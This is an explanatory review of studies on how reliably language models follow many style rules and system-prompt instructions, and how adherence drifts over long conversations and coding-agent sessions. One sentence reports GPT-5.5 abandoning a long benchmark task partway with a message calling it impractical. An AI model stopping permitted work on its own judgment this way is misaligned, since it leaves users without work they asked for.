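Reports that a model can follow hundreds or even thousands of instructions usually rest on tests of a much easier kind of rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words and counts each word as one instruction. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68%. According to *Instruction Capacity*, some models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily or fell sharply from the start. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

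Those scores are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools, reran the test in May 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first reproduced the old curves on three of the original models. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000. Past that point, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through with a message that the request was impractical.

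Arize acknowledges that including required words is only a stand-in for following other kinds of instruction. This measure probably overstates how well a model follows style rules, because a required word needs to appear only once, anywhere in the report. A rule such as "no sentence over 20 words" applies to every sentence, so the model can break it at any point.

Models have trouble with far fewer rules when the program-checked rules are more varied. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for an essay. *Instruction Capacity* reports that by 80 rules, practically no reply was free of violations. This can happen even if a model follows most of the rules. If it followed each one 95% of the time, only about 2% of its replies would meet all 80.

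*Prompt Design at Scale* also compared placing the same 160 rules in the system prompt and in the user's message. Moving them to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. If the settings box seems not to work, pasting a long list of rules into the chat could therefore help or hurt, depending on the model.

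Real system prompts for AI agents contain far fewer than 80 rules, but models still often break some of them. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), which come from actual agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. The best model tested followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

### Format rules during a demanding task

A rule may also fail because the request takes more work. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 IFEval prompts, each asking for a piece of writing under a format rule, and added a second task to the same message. These are the shares of replies that obeyed the rule:

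| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| A trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The effect depended heavily on the type of rule. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's success rate fell by 50 points for ending the reply with a given phrase and by 44 points for writing an exact number of bullet points. Compliance with rules against commas or particular words hardly fell in any of the three models. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so these figures are rough.

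Mittal compares this to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. A ban on commas applies to every word the model writes, but a rule requiring a closing phrase applies only at the end, after hundreds of words about something else.

A simpler explanation for part of the result could be that the model applies the rule only to the essay. If it writes the essay, closes it with the required phrase and then solves the maths problem, the phrase is no longer at the end of the reply and the check fails. Extra bullet points in the maths answer would likewise cause a check for an exact number to fail. Whenever a user asks for two things at once, a standing rule in a settings box has the same ambiguity about whether it covers the whole reply or only part of it.

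Mittal also put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end of the message, and compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. The reminder may not account for all of that increase, because these prompts left out the original writing task, so the replies were shorter and the models had less to do. A smaller experiment with up to five rules at once compared the same prompts with and without a reminder. There, the reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average and sometimes lowered it.

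Models can be less likely to follow several rules at once when the task is also difficult. Given five rules, o4-mini followed all of them in 55.0% of replies when there were no maths problems to solve and in 32.5% when there were three. Llama 3.3 fell from 95.0% to 75.0%, while DeepSeek stayed at 65.0%. However, each of these scores is based on few prompts.

### Fifteen rules in a settings box

Suppose a user has written fifteen style rules and all of them apply to every reply. If failures were independent, the results would be:

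| Chance of meeting each rule | Replies that meet all fifteen | Average number of rules broken per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 46% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 86% | 0.15 |

The nearest measurement comes from ComplexIF's judge-scored tasks with 15 to 20 criteria. On average, models met 84% of the individual criteria and met all of them in 28.3% of replies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 94.6% and 51.4%. If failures were independent, multiplying the per-criterion rates would predict about 9% flawless replies on average and 40% for Opus. The actual shares are noticeably higher because failures cluster in the same replies. Only 24 tasks are this long, so the margins of error are wide.

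A user with fifteen rules should therefore expect the assistant to follow most of them most of the time, but to break at least one in many replies. Fewer replies may break a rule in ordinary use, because some rules apply only occasionally. A preference for metric units, for example, doesn't affect a poem. If six of the fifteen rules apply to a reply, an assistant that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all six 74% of the time.

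In Mittal's experiments, assistants followed rules about exact counts and closing phrases poorly but followed plain prohibitions well. Even so, ChatGPT kept using em dashes when told not to, which shows that a ban can fail when it goes against a model's habits. Adding a rule that conflicts with another is worse than leaving it out, because the assistant must then break one of them, and the user may not know which it will follow.

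Deleting rules that don't matter is the most dependable improvement, since it removes chances to fail. It is less certain that deleting them also makes a model more likely to follow each remaining rule. GPT-4o followed 85% of individual rules when Harada and colleagues gave it ten and 89% when they gave it five, but the models tested in ComplexIF were no more likely to meet a single constraint than to meet each of three.

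## Does adherence fall as a conversation gets longer?

An assistant can follow a format instruction for several turns and then stop. In one conversation from *CoReflect* (2026), which tests chatbots in long exchanges, the user asks for a table of intermediate values and results. The model produces the table at first but later goes back to paragraphs, though its content is still correct.

A missed instruction late in a conversation could be drift or an isolated slip. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking the same question at several points in one conversation, which SysBench didn't do.

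### The same question at every turn

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. The assistant might be told "Always reply in French", and the user might be told to be constantly joyful.

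After eight turns, the researchers went back through the conversation and, at each turn, replaced the user's message with a fixed test question, such as what a tourist does in London. A short program scored the assistant's answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. They kept the test questions and answers out of the conversation, so a test at the third turn couldn't influence the one at the fourth.

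Li and colleagues' benchmark has 100 system prompts, which cover languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. Over 200 conversations between two chatbots, Llama 2 70B's average score fell significantly within eight turns. GPT-3.5 drifted as well. Llama 2 also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a blank system prompt for the other chatbot and concluded that the competing style hadn't caused the drift.

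Each score covers a single turn, regardless of earlier ones, so the decline can't come from failures adding up across turns. But both models are obsolete, and eight turns of chat may have filled much of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window.

Later in 2024, tests using a benchmark called Multi-IF showed declines in stronger models. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of such tests, explains that Multi-IF expands IFEval's prompts into 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. All 14 models failed more often with each turn, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. The instructions also became more demanding as the conversations went on, so the decline combines the effects of length and extra rules.

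### Fifty turns with rules from real chats

SEQUOR, the May 2026 benchmark from Canaverde and colleagues, uses conversations of 50 turns. Its 1,446 rules come from a collection of a million conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023. A language model extracted candidate rules, and filters kept those that suit many kinds of request and that small models don't already follow by default. The rules include "Use academic style", "Write 2 paragraphs" and "Don't use any pronouns". This filtering makes SEQUOR harder than a typical set of preferences, some of which an assistant would satisfy without being told.

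The researchers generated 200 imaginary people and, for each, 50 questions that follow the person through a day. No question depends on the answer to an earlier one. They combined these questions with five arrangements of rules, or regimes. Two regimes have a faster and a slower version, which makes seven sets of 200 conversations, or 1,400 in total. The user states every rule in a message, such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". No rule appears in the system prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about rules written in a settings box.

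Per-turn accuracy is the share of replies at a given turn that meet every rule then in force, so compounding over turns can't lower it. These are the falls between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points:

| Regime | Rules the model must follow | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One rule from the first turn | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Three rules from the first turn | 37.5 | 24.4 |
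| Replace | One rule at a time, with a new one every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Add | One rule at first, a second from turn 11 and a third from turn 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Everything | Up to three rules, which come and go at random | 27.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are percentage points, found by subtracting one pass rate from another, although Canaverde and colleagues write them as percentages. Nearly all the individual models' falls are multiples of half a point, which equals one conversation in 200. In their text, they give an average of 63 for Add, presumably because they also count the faster version, which adds a rule every five turns.

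Ten of the eleven models are open, and several of those are small, so the averages mostly describe open models. With a single rule, adherence fell by between 4.5 points (GLM-4.7-Flash) and 54.5 points (Gemma 3 4B). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best over all the regimes and lost 10.5 points with a single rule. That figure comes from 200 conversations and has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. The measured decline is also slightly too small, because the judge marks about 12% of correct replies as failures. If the judge's error rates stay the same throughout, a real fall of 12 points would be measured as about 10.5.

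The drop in how often an assistant follows three rules at once seems to result from the drop for each single rule. Suppose an assistant follows any one rule 95% of the time at turn 1, which is a guess, and 84.5% at turn 50. If failures are independent, it follows all three in 86% of replies at the start (0.95³) and 60% at the end (0.845³). That is a fall of 25 points, close to Gemini's 24.4.

The large figure for Add overstates drift, because it compares replies under one rule with replies under three. It is fairer to compare Add with Tuples once both have three rules. From the turn that introduces the third rule, Add has the lowest accuracy of any regime, so models follow three rules less accurately when the rules are added one at a time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new one. Alternatively, the model may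 be imitating the 20 replies already in the conversation, which don't follow the third rule.

### New rules in old conversations

The Replace regime helps separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the rule's age. Every ten turns, the user tells the model to forget the old rule and follow a new one. Average accuracy then returns to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a model can still follow a new rule after 40 turns of conversation, and the later questions aren't much harder in themselves.

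But adherence to the new rule falls quickly. By turn 50, only the tenth turn under the last rule, average accuracy is 22.7 points below its starting level. In the Single regime, models took 49 turns to lose 26.1 points. Canaverde and colleagues also note that accuracy often falls more sharply after a replacement than after the first turn. Models may therefore follow a style request at first when it comes late in a long chat, but their adherence may fall sooner than if the same request had come at the start.

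Some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, which in the Single regime could include the rule. This probably affected GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations in that regime averaged 95,000 tokens and sometimes ran much longer. But it can't be the main cause of the decline, because GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5 points in the Single regime and 41 in Everything, where the active rules were never more than 15 turns old. Gemini also declined, even though its context window holds over a million tokens, far more than any of these conversations contained.

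### Conversations that end after three failures

In EvolIF, the benchmark introduced in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the length of a conversation depends on the model's performance. The conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row and the simulated user runs out of patience. (The printed formula for this reverses success and failure, but the text is clear.) The paper first appeared in November 2025, and Jia and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026.

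EvolIF has 150 conversations. The simulated user may stay on a subject, start a new one or return to an old one, and it adds, drops and changes rules along the way. Programs check nine of the twelve groups of rules, including length, letter case and bullet points. A judge model checks the other three, which are emotion, writing style and suitability for an age group. These are the results for four of the ten models:

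| Model | Average length in turns | Turns with every rule met | Longest run of such turns | Share of turns with every rule met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 61.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 48.2% |

GPT-5's figure of 19 turns depends heavily on the stopping rule, so it isn't a fixed limit on how long the model can follow instructions. Jia and colleagues also calculated an endurance score, which adds up the share of rules met at each turn. GPT-5 scored 17.1 when the user left after three failures in a row, and 7.0 when the user left after the first.

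A little arithmetic shows that the failures come in clusters. If a model failed each turn independently with probability f, the average number of turns before three failures in a row would be

$$N = \frac{1 - f^3}{f^3\,(1 - f)}$$

GPT-5 failed 27.1% of its turns. If every turn had the same independent chance of failure, a conversation that ends after three failures in a row would last about 68 turns on average. GPT-5's conversations lasted 19 turns, so one failure must make another more likely, or some conversations must be much harder than others.

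Drift could produce such clusters, as could a model copying its own mistakes, but so would a difficult rule that stays in force for several turns. Across the ten models, the pass rate was 89% for avoiding forbidden words and only 36% for using a keyword an exact number of times. If a weak model has to follow a keyword rule for three turns, the conversation will often end at that point, however short it has been.

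Many conversations ended around turns 4 and 5, and again around turns 11 and 12. Jia and colleagues interpret these clusters as signs of limits on how much complexity the models can track. The first cluster is at least partly a result of the test's design, since no conversation can end before its third turn and those too hard for a model will end soon after. Rules also tend to accumulate, so later turns are usually harder. EvolIF is useful for ranking models by how long they keep a demanding user satisfied, but it can't isolate the effect of length.

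### No decline in ten turns

In ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, which have four to ten turns, Xu and colleagues estimated that the success rate rose by 0.53 percentage points with each extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about two points between four-turn and ten-turn conversations.

The age of a rule didn't matter either. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules stated just before the final reply. The first rule in each conversation is as old as the conversation is long, so these tasks can't fully separate the effects of age and length. But adherence to rules introduced later didn't consistently decline with age.

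Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found much the same in most of the seven models they tested. A user states one rule at the start, such as exactly three bullet points in every reply. The following questions never repeat it and increasingly tempt the model to break it, for example by asking for the pros and cons of each approach. A reply passes only if it follows the rule and also completes the request. The average pass rates were:

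| Turn | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass | 90.9% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 90.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell ten points between turns 3 and 12, while the other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't decline on average. Each model gave only about 25 replies at each of these turns, so Gemini's drop amounts to two or three replies and could be chance. Its low overall pass rate of 62.4% is much better established, and would be a problem for users even if it didn't fall during a conversation.

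Zhu and Yuan also copied each conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to state the rule instead of answering the next request. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports the same mismatch between recalling and following rules in conversations where a model helps to develop ideas. Good memory for facts is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep following a style instruction. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o still recalled all 12 facts from a conversation correctly after 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model did so after 200, but listing facts is easier than applying a rule to every reply.

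When adherence falls, it may later level off. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, it levelled off after the second turn, even though the ideas kept getting more complex. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' behaviour moved from a reference version and found that the distance stabilised. If adherence to style settings follows this pattern, the fiftieth reply could be about as reliable as the tenth. In SEQUOR, however, average accuracy under one rule kept falling as conversations went on.

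### Why SEQUOR and ComplexIF disagree

Conversation length is the obvious explanation, and Xu and colleagues raise it. A decline that takes 30 turns to appear can't show up in ten. Zhu and Yuan's flat results up to turn 12 fit this. But in SEQUOR's Replace regime, adherence falls by more than 20 points within ten turns of a new rule, though the conversation has already run for 40 turns under other rules. Li and colleagues also saw drift within eight turns, though in much weaker models.

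SEQUOR and ComplexIF both tested GPT-oss-120B, so the choice of models explains less of the difference between their results than one might expect. In SEQUOR, the model's score fell 35.5 points over 50 turns with a single rule. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues checked each model separately and found no consistent decline in adherence as a rule got older.

A more promising explanation is who wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, the model reads its own, including any that broke the rule. In ComplexIF, it reads replies that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in advance. If those replies follow the rules, they give the model examples to follow. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants call other software, also uses fixed histories, all of them correct. One large Llama model seemed to do better as these conversations grew longer, and the paper offers the same explanation. SysBench gives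 more direct evidence, since correcting a model's earlier replies generally improved its later ones.

ComplexIF excluded tasks that a strong model couldn't solve, which may also hide a decline in adherence. If long conversations made some tasks too hard for that model, only the easier long tasks would be left.

Scoring only the last reply shouldn't make much difference, because SEQUOR's figure for turn 50 also counts only the replies at that turn. Earlier failures affect the figure only if they influence what the model writes next. Scoring every turn, however, lets researchers see where a decline begins.

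ComplexIF and SEQUOR also use different rules. When a model can't reliably solve ComplexIF's word puzzles even in a short conversation, its accuracy has less room to fall if it loses track of the instruction in a longer one. SEQUOR's rules are closer to what people ask for, and accuracy starts high, so a decline is easier to detect.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test several of these explanations, since they predict different results. Researchers would give a model a single rule, then ask the same test question at turns 2, 10, 25 and 50, removing each answer before the conversation continued. They would run two versions with the same user messages, one containing the model's own earlier replies and the other containing replies that a checker had confirmed followed the rule.

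| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Adherence falls equally in both versions | The length of the conversation, or the distance from the rule |
| It falls only when the model reads its own replies | Earlier slips that lead to later ones |
| It falls in both versions, but more with the model's own replies | Both |
| It falls in neither version | Something else in SEQUOR, such as its choice of rules or models |

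If adherence fell by turn 10 only when the conversation history contained the model's own replies, the fixed histories would explain ComplexIF's null result. If adherence held steady until turn 10 with both kinds of history and fell by turn 50, conversation length would be the better explanation.

Researchers would need roughly 700 conversations in each version of the test to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%, compared with SEQUOR's 200 in each set. They should also ask each question in a fresh conversation that contains only the rule. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for controlling style by changing a model's internal activity, includes a comparison like this. Over turns 2 to 10, the method scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone. Its overall score at turn 10 was 0.75, so the conversation itself made a considerable difference.

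Running each test twice, once with the rule in the system prompt and once with it in a user message, would show whether SEQUOR's results also apply to style settings.

### A standing rule for a coding agent

Programmers often give a coding agent a file of standing instructions, which it reads at the start of each session. The file serves a similar purpose to a settings box. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested one simple format rule in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent had to begin every function (a self-contained piece of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked".

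The rule is easy to understand, and a program can check it exactly. Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. Lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 had no detectable effect.

Compliance did change within a session. Each further function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If an agent complies 80% of the time on its first function, its odds are 4 to 1. By the fifteenth function they are

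$$4 \times 0.944^{14} \approx 1.8$$

which is a 64% chance.

The average combines very different patterns across tasks. When the agent built an analytics page, the odds of compliance fell by 17% per function, but when it set up a login system, there was no overall trend. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, so omissions often began early. After the first omission, the agent still complied 55% of the time.

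Compliance also depended on the type of file. On the analytics task, compliance in files that hold reusable parts of a page fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the latest ones. It stayed high in files that define whole pages or layouts. An average over the whole session can therefore rise or fall because the agent moves from one kind of work to another.

McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it only during the analysis, so the finding needs independent replication. On average, adherence also fell in a second code project and with Claude Opus 4.6. Each session contains only one user message, followed by a long series of the agent's own actions, so the decline is evidence that adherence can fall as a model produces more work by itself, without a user changing the subject or adding rules.

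### Which models have long-conversation results

The models with the longest tests are mostly not the ones that people pay for:

| Study | Length | Where the rule is | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 turns | System prompt | Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 |
| Canaverde and colleagues | 50 turns | User messages | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-235B |
| Jia and colleagues | Until three failures in a row | User messages | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
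| Xu and colleagues, program-checked tasks | 4 to 10 turns | User messages | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Zhu and Yuan, main test | 12 turns | User message | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| McMillan | About 16 functions on the longer tasks | Instruction file | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |

Zhu and Yuan also ran smaller tests of up to 50 turns, but they treat these only as supporting evidence. None of the studies includes a model as new as GPT-6.2 Astra, and none tests a system-prompt rule over 50 turns with a leading model. The longest turn-by-turn measurements of a system-prompt style rule in these studies cover eight turns, with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

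## Why do assistants slip back into their default style, and what helps?

An assistant that stops following a style setting tends to return to habits from its training, such as headings, bullet points and long answers. This may happen because the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, or because the model copies its own earlier slips. The trained habit may also have been stronger than the instruction from the start.

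These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different patterns of failure. If attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows, slips should be more common later on. If the assistant copies its own earlier replies, slips should be more common after the first one. A habit from training can break a rule in the first reply.

### How attention to the system prompt thins

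A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, parts of the model called attention heads give a weight to every token already in the input, and each head's weights add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model writes next. The share that goes to the system prompt is

$$\pi = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i$$

where S is the set of tokens in the system prompt and α is the weight of each one. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 5% in a 4,000-token one.

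Li and colleagues, who had measured drift by letting two chatbots talk to each other, tracked this share in a small model, Llama 2 7B. It stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

One explanation for the steps uses a simplified mathematical model, in which each token is a direction in space and the system prompt's tokens all lie within a narrow cone. Text the assistant writes stays close to that cone, so the prompt keeps its influence. The user's messages point in other directions and widen the cone, which weakens that influence.

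If so, an assistant working alone shouldn't drift much. But McMillan's coding agent left out more of the required comments as its sessions went on, even though each session had only one user message. The two results may still be compatible, because a coding agent also reads files and error messages, which would widen the cone in the same way.

The published plot covers one attention head in 12 conversations. For SysBench, Qin and colleagues averaged over all the heads in three open models. The system prompt's share of attention and the share of unbroken conversations both fell faster when the messages in a conversation were related. GLM-4-9B gave the system prompt more attention than Llama 3.1 8B did in the first three turns and less after that. In the related conversations, it also had more unbroken conversations than Llama through the third turn and fewer from the fourth.

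That is suggestive, but the gap was small. By the fifth turn, Llama had about 24 unbroken conversations out of 356 and GLM about 13. In the conversations with unrelated messages, Llama was already slightly ahead at the first turn, when its attention to the prompt was still lower.

Qin and colleagues also moved the text of the system prompt into a user message, and the attention it received hardly changed, so the label "system" doesn't attract extra attention by itself in these models. Qin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to follow its system prompt depends more on its training data. A comparison by Li and colleagues supports this. The system prompt received more attention in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had extra training on human feedback, than in the original version.

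### Turning the attention back up

All these measurements are correlations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only saw attention and adherence fall together. They therefore tried raising the attention artificially, with a method they call split-softmax. It changes every weight α to

$$\alpha'_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

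where k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength. At k = 1 nothing changes. If the system prompt has 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.04, which is 20%. The rest of the conversation then shares 80% instead of 96%. Within each part, the tokens keep their relative weights.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on Llama 2 70B. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, hidden from the user. The other, classifier-free guidance, calculates the next word with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods made the model follow its system prompt better but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at equal losses on the exam.

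Split-softmax did at least as well as classifier-free guidance and repetition on average over 16-turn conversations. Classifier-free guidance worked very well for the first reply but then became less effective. Split-softmax was better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition was better later, when drift is worst.

The experiment shows that extra attention makes a system prompt more effective. It doesn't prove that declining attention caused the drift, because a stronger prompt would help whatever the cause. It also tested only five system prompts on one model that is now obsolete. Split-softmax and activation steering both require access to the model's internal workings, so customers of a closed model can't use either, but they can repeat the prompt.

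### Copying earlier replies

A model's earlier replies also serve as examples for its later ones, so if one reply includes a table that the system prompt forbids, later replies may be more likely to include tables too.

Qin and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with correct ones and measured how much the next reply improved. The first turn has no earlier replies to replace, so any difference there is due to chance and gives an estimate of the noise. Correct histories clearly helped in the conversations with related messages, most of all for ERNIE-4, whose performance had fallen especially steeply. In the conversations with unrelated messages, the changes were no larger than the noise.

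This evidence for copying is limited because, when each message builds on the last, a correct reply also supplies facts that the next answer needs. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with style. The conversations with unrelated messages, which are closer to everyday use of a style setting, showed no clear benefit.

A later experiment removed the old replies instead of correcting them. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on lasting rules, such as starting every reply with the letter O. The paper's system always kept the rules in the model's input. The adherence score was 6.63 when the system also kept all the model's earlier replies and 7.89 when it discarded them all.

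The old replies evidently made the assistant worse at following the rule, perhaps because it copied them or because the extra text drew its attention away from the rule. Replacing them with replies of the same length that follow the rule would distinguish these explanations.

Copying also can't be automatic. McMillan's coding agent still added the required comment 55% of the time after its first omission.

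### Habits that outlast instructions

Some failures happen in a single short exchange, where there is no long history to dilute the instruction and no earlier reply to copy. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests that go against what models learn in training, half in English and half in Chinese. Some ask for deliberate spelling mistakes or wrong answers. Others forbid the usual format, for example by asking for ten tips on building a good physique without a numbered list, bullet points or separate paragraphs.

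The researchers argue that the people who write training examples nearly always present advice as a list, so models learn the list along with the advice. Judge models scored the replies. These are some of the English results for unusual formats and for another broken habit, writing computer code without explanatory comments:

| Model | Unusual format | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 72.7 | 83.7 |
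| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 57.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6 | 75.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 47.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 21.7 | 85.4 |

The format scores come from only about 41 English requests, so each has a margin of error of around 15 points. Even so, the difference between the two versions of Qwen3-235B is too large to be chance. The version without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this benchmark, so a model can be good at adding an unusual feature to a reply and still be bad at leaving out a usual one.

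The two Qwen versions had different training, which may explain part of the gap. But Doubao-Seed-1.6, a single model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, also scored higher overall with reasoning on. He and colleagues had found that reasoning made little difference to most models on ordinary system prompts. Reasoning may help more with habits because the model can identify that its usual format is forbidden before it starts writing.

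Reasoning made no such difference to code comments, which every model in the table left out more reliably than lists. A model can drop a comment without changing anything else, but it has to write different sentences to give ten pieces of advice without a list. Training habits therefore vary in strength, and a model that obeys one ban may not obey another.

### The em dash

The best-known example of such a habit is ChatGPT's use of em dashes. It used so many that readers began to treat them as a sign of machine writing, and telling it to stop often failed. According to heise online's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*, OpenAI knew about the problem but had not been able to solve it.

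On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users tell it in their custom instructions not to use em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win" (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users*, 2025).

OpenAI was more cautious, saying that ChatGPT was "better at" avoiding em dashes if a user's custom instructions asked for it, according to Heise online. The default style still included them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* added that a request in the chat might not work. Altman's post gave no figures, so it doesn't show whether "finally" means every reply or most of them.

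Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, published measurements four months later. Freeburg asked 12 models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. For four models, a further version of the request also banned em dashes. These are the em dashes per 1,000 words for those four:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
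|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown, no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the last row measures disobedience, because a ban on Markdown doesn't mention dashes. GPT-4.1 left out two-thirds of its em dashes when told to leave out all of them. If the remaining dashes fell at random, a 200-word reply would contain 0.77 of them on average, and

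$$e^{-0.77} \approx 46\%$$

of such replies would contain none. For DeepSeek V3, the figure would be about 73%. GPT-4.1 did worse still in essays of 5,000 words, with 6.97 banned dashes per 1,000 words.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each used no dashes in about 10,000 words. Given samples of that size, their true rates could still be as high as 0.3 dashes per 1,000 words, or about one dash in every 17 replies of 200 words.

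None of this tests Altman's claim directly, because Freeburg put the instructions in the request itself and used no system prompt, custom instructions or ChatGPT. But GPT-5.4's result suggests that OpenAI changed more than the handling of custom instructions. In the comparison of all 12 models, with no instruction given, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. A ban on em dashes is easier to follow for a model that rarely uses them by default.

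### Is the em dash left over from Markdown?

Freeburg also suggests that the habit comes from training on Markdown, the format of much of the best-organised text online. Markdown uses hyphens to mark list items and divide sections, so a model may learn to put a dash wherever one unit of meaning ends and another begins. If a user forbids Markdown, the headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

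The first part of that prediction held for nearly every model. In the 12-model comparison, the instruction removed all headings, lists and bold text from the essays of 11 models and most of them from the twelfth's. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. GPT-4.1 kept 86% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 2%. Two Llama models never used any, with or without the instruction.

Freeburg attributes these differences to the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour to suit human raters. On this account, Markdown creates the tendency, and later training strengthens or removes it. Freeburg acknowledges that this theory can fit any result, since a high rate can be explained by training that strengthened the tendency and a low rate by training that suppressed it.

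Direct evidence for the Markdown stage is thin. Before this later training, Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the finished version used none. Other writers have suggested that the habit comes from nineteenth-century books, or that raters think em dashes look educated. The essays don't contain enough evidence to choose between these explanations, but they show that models from different companies have very different habits and that a developer can change them.

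An assistant can follow an instruction that goes against a strong habit. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly as many em dashes as DeepSeek V3, but it used none when they were banned.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

In Zhu and Yuan's study, models could usually still repeat the rule they had just broken, so an assistant that goes back to bullet points has not necessarily forgotten the instruction. A larger study from April 2026 examined this more closely.

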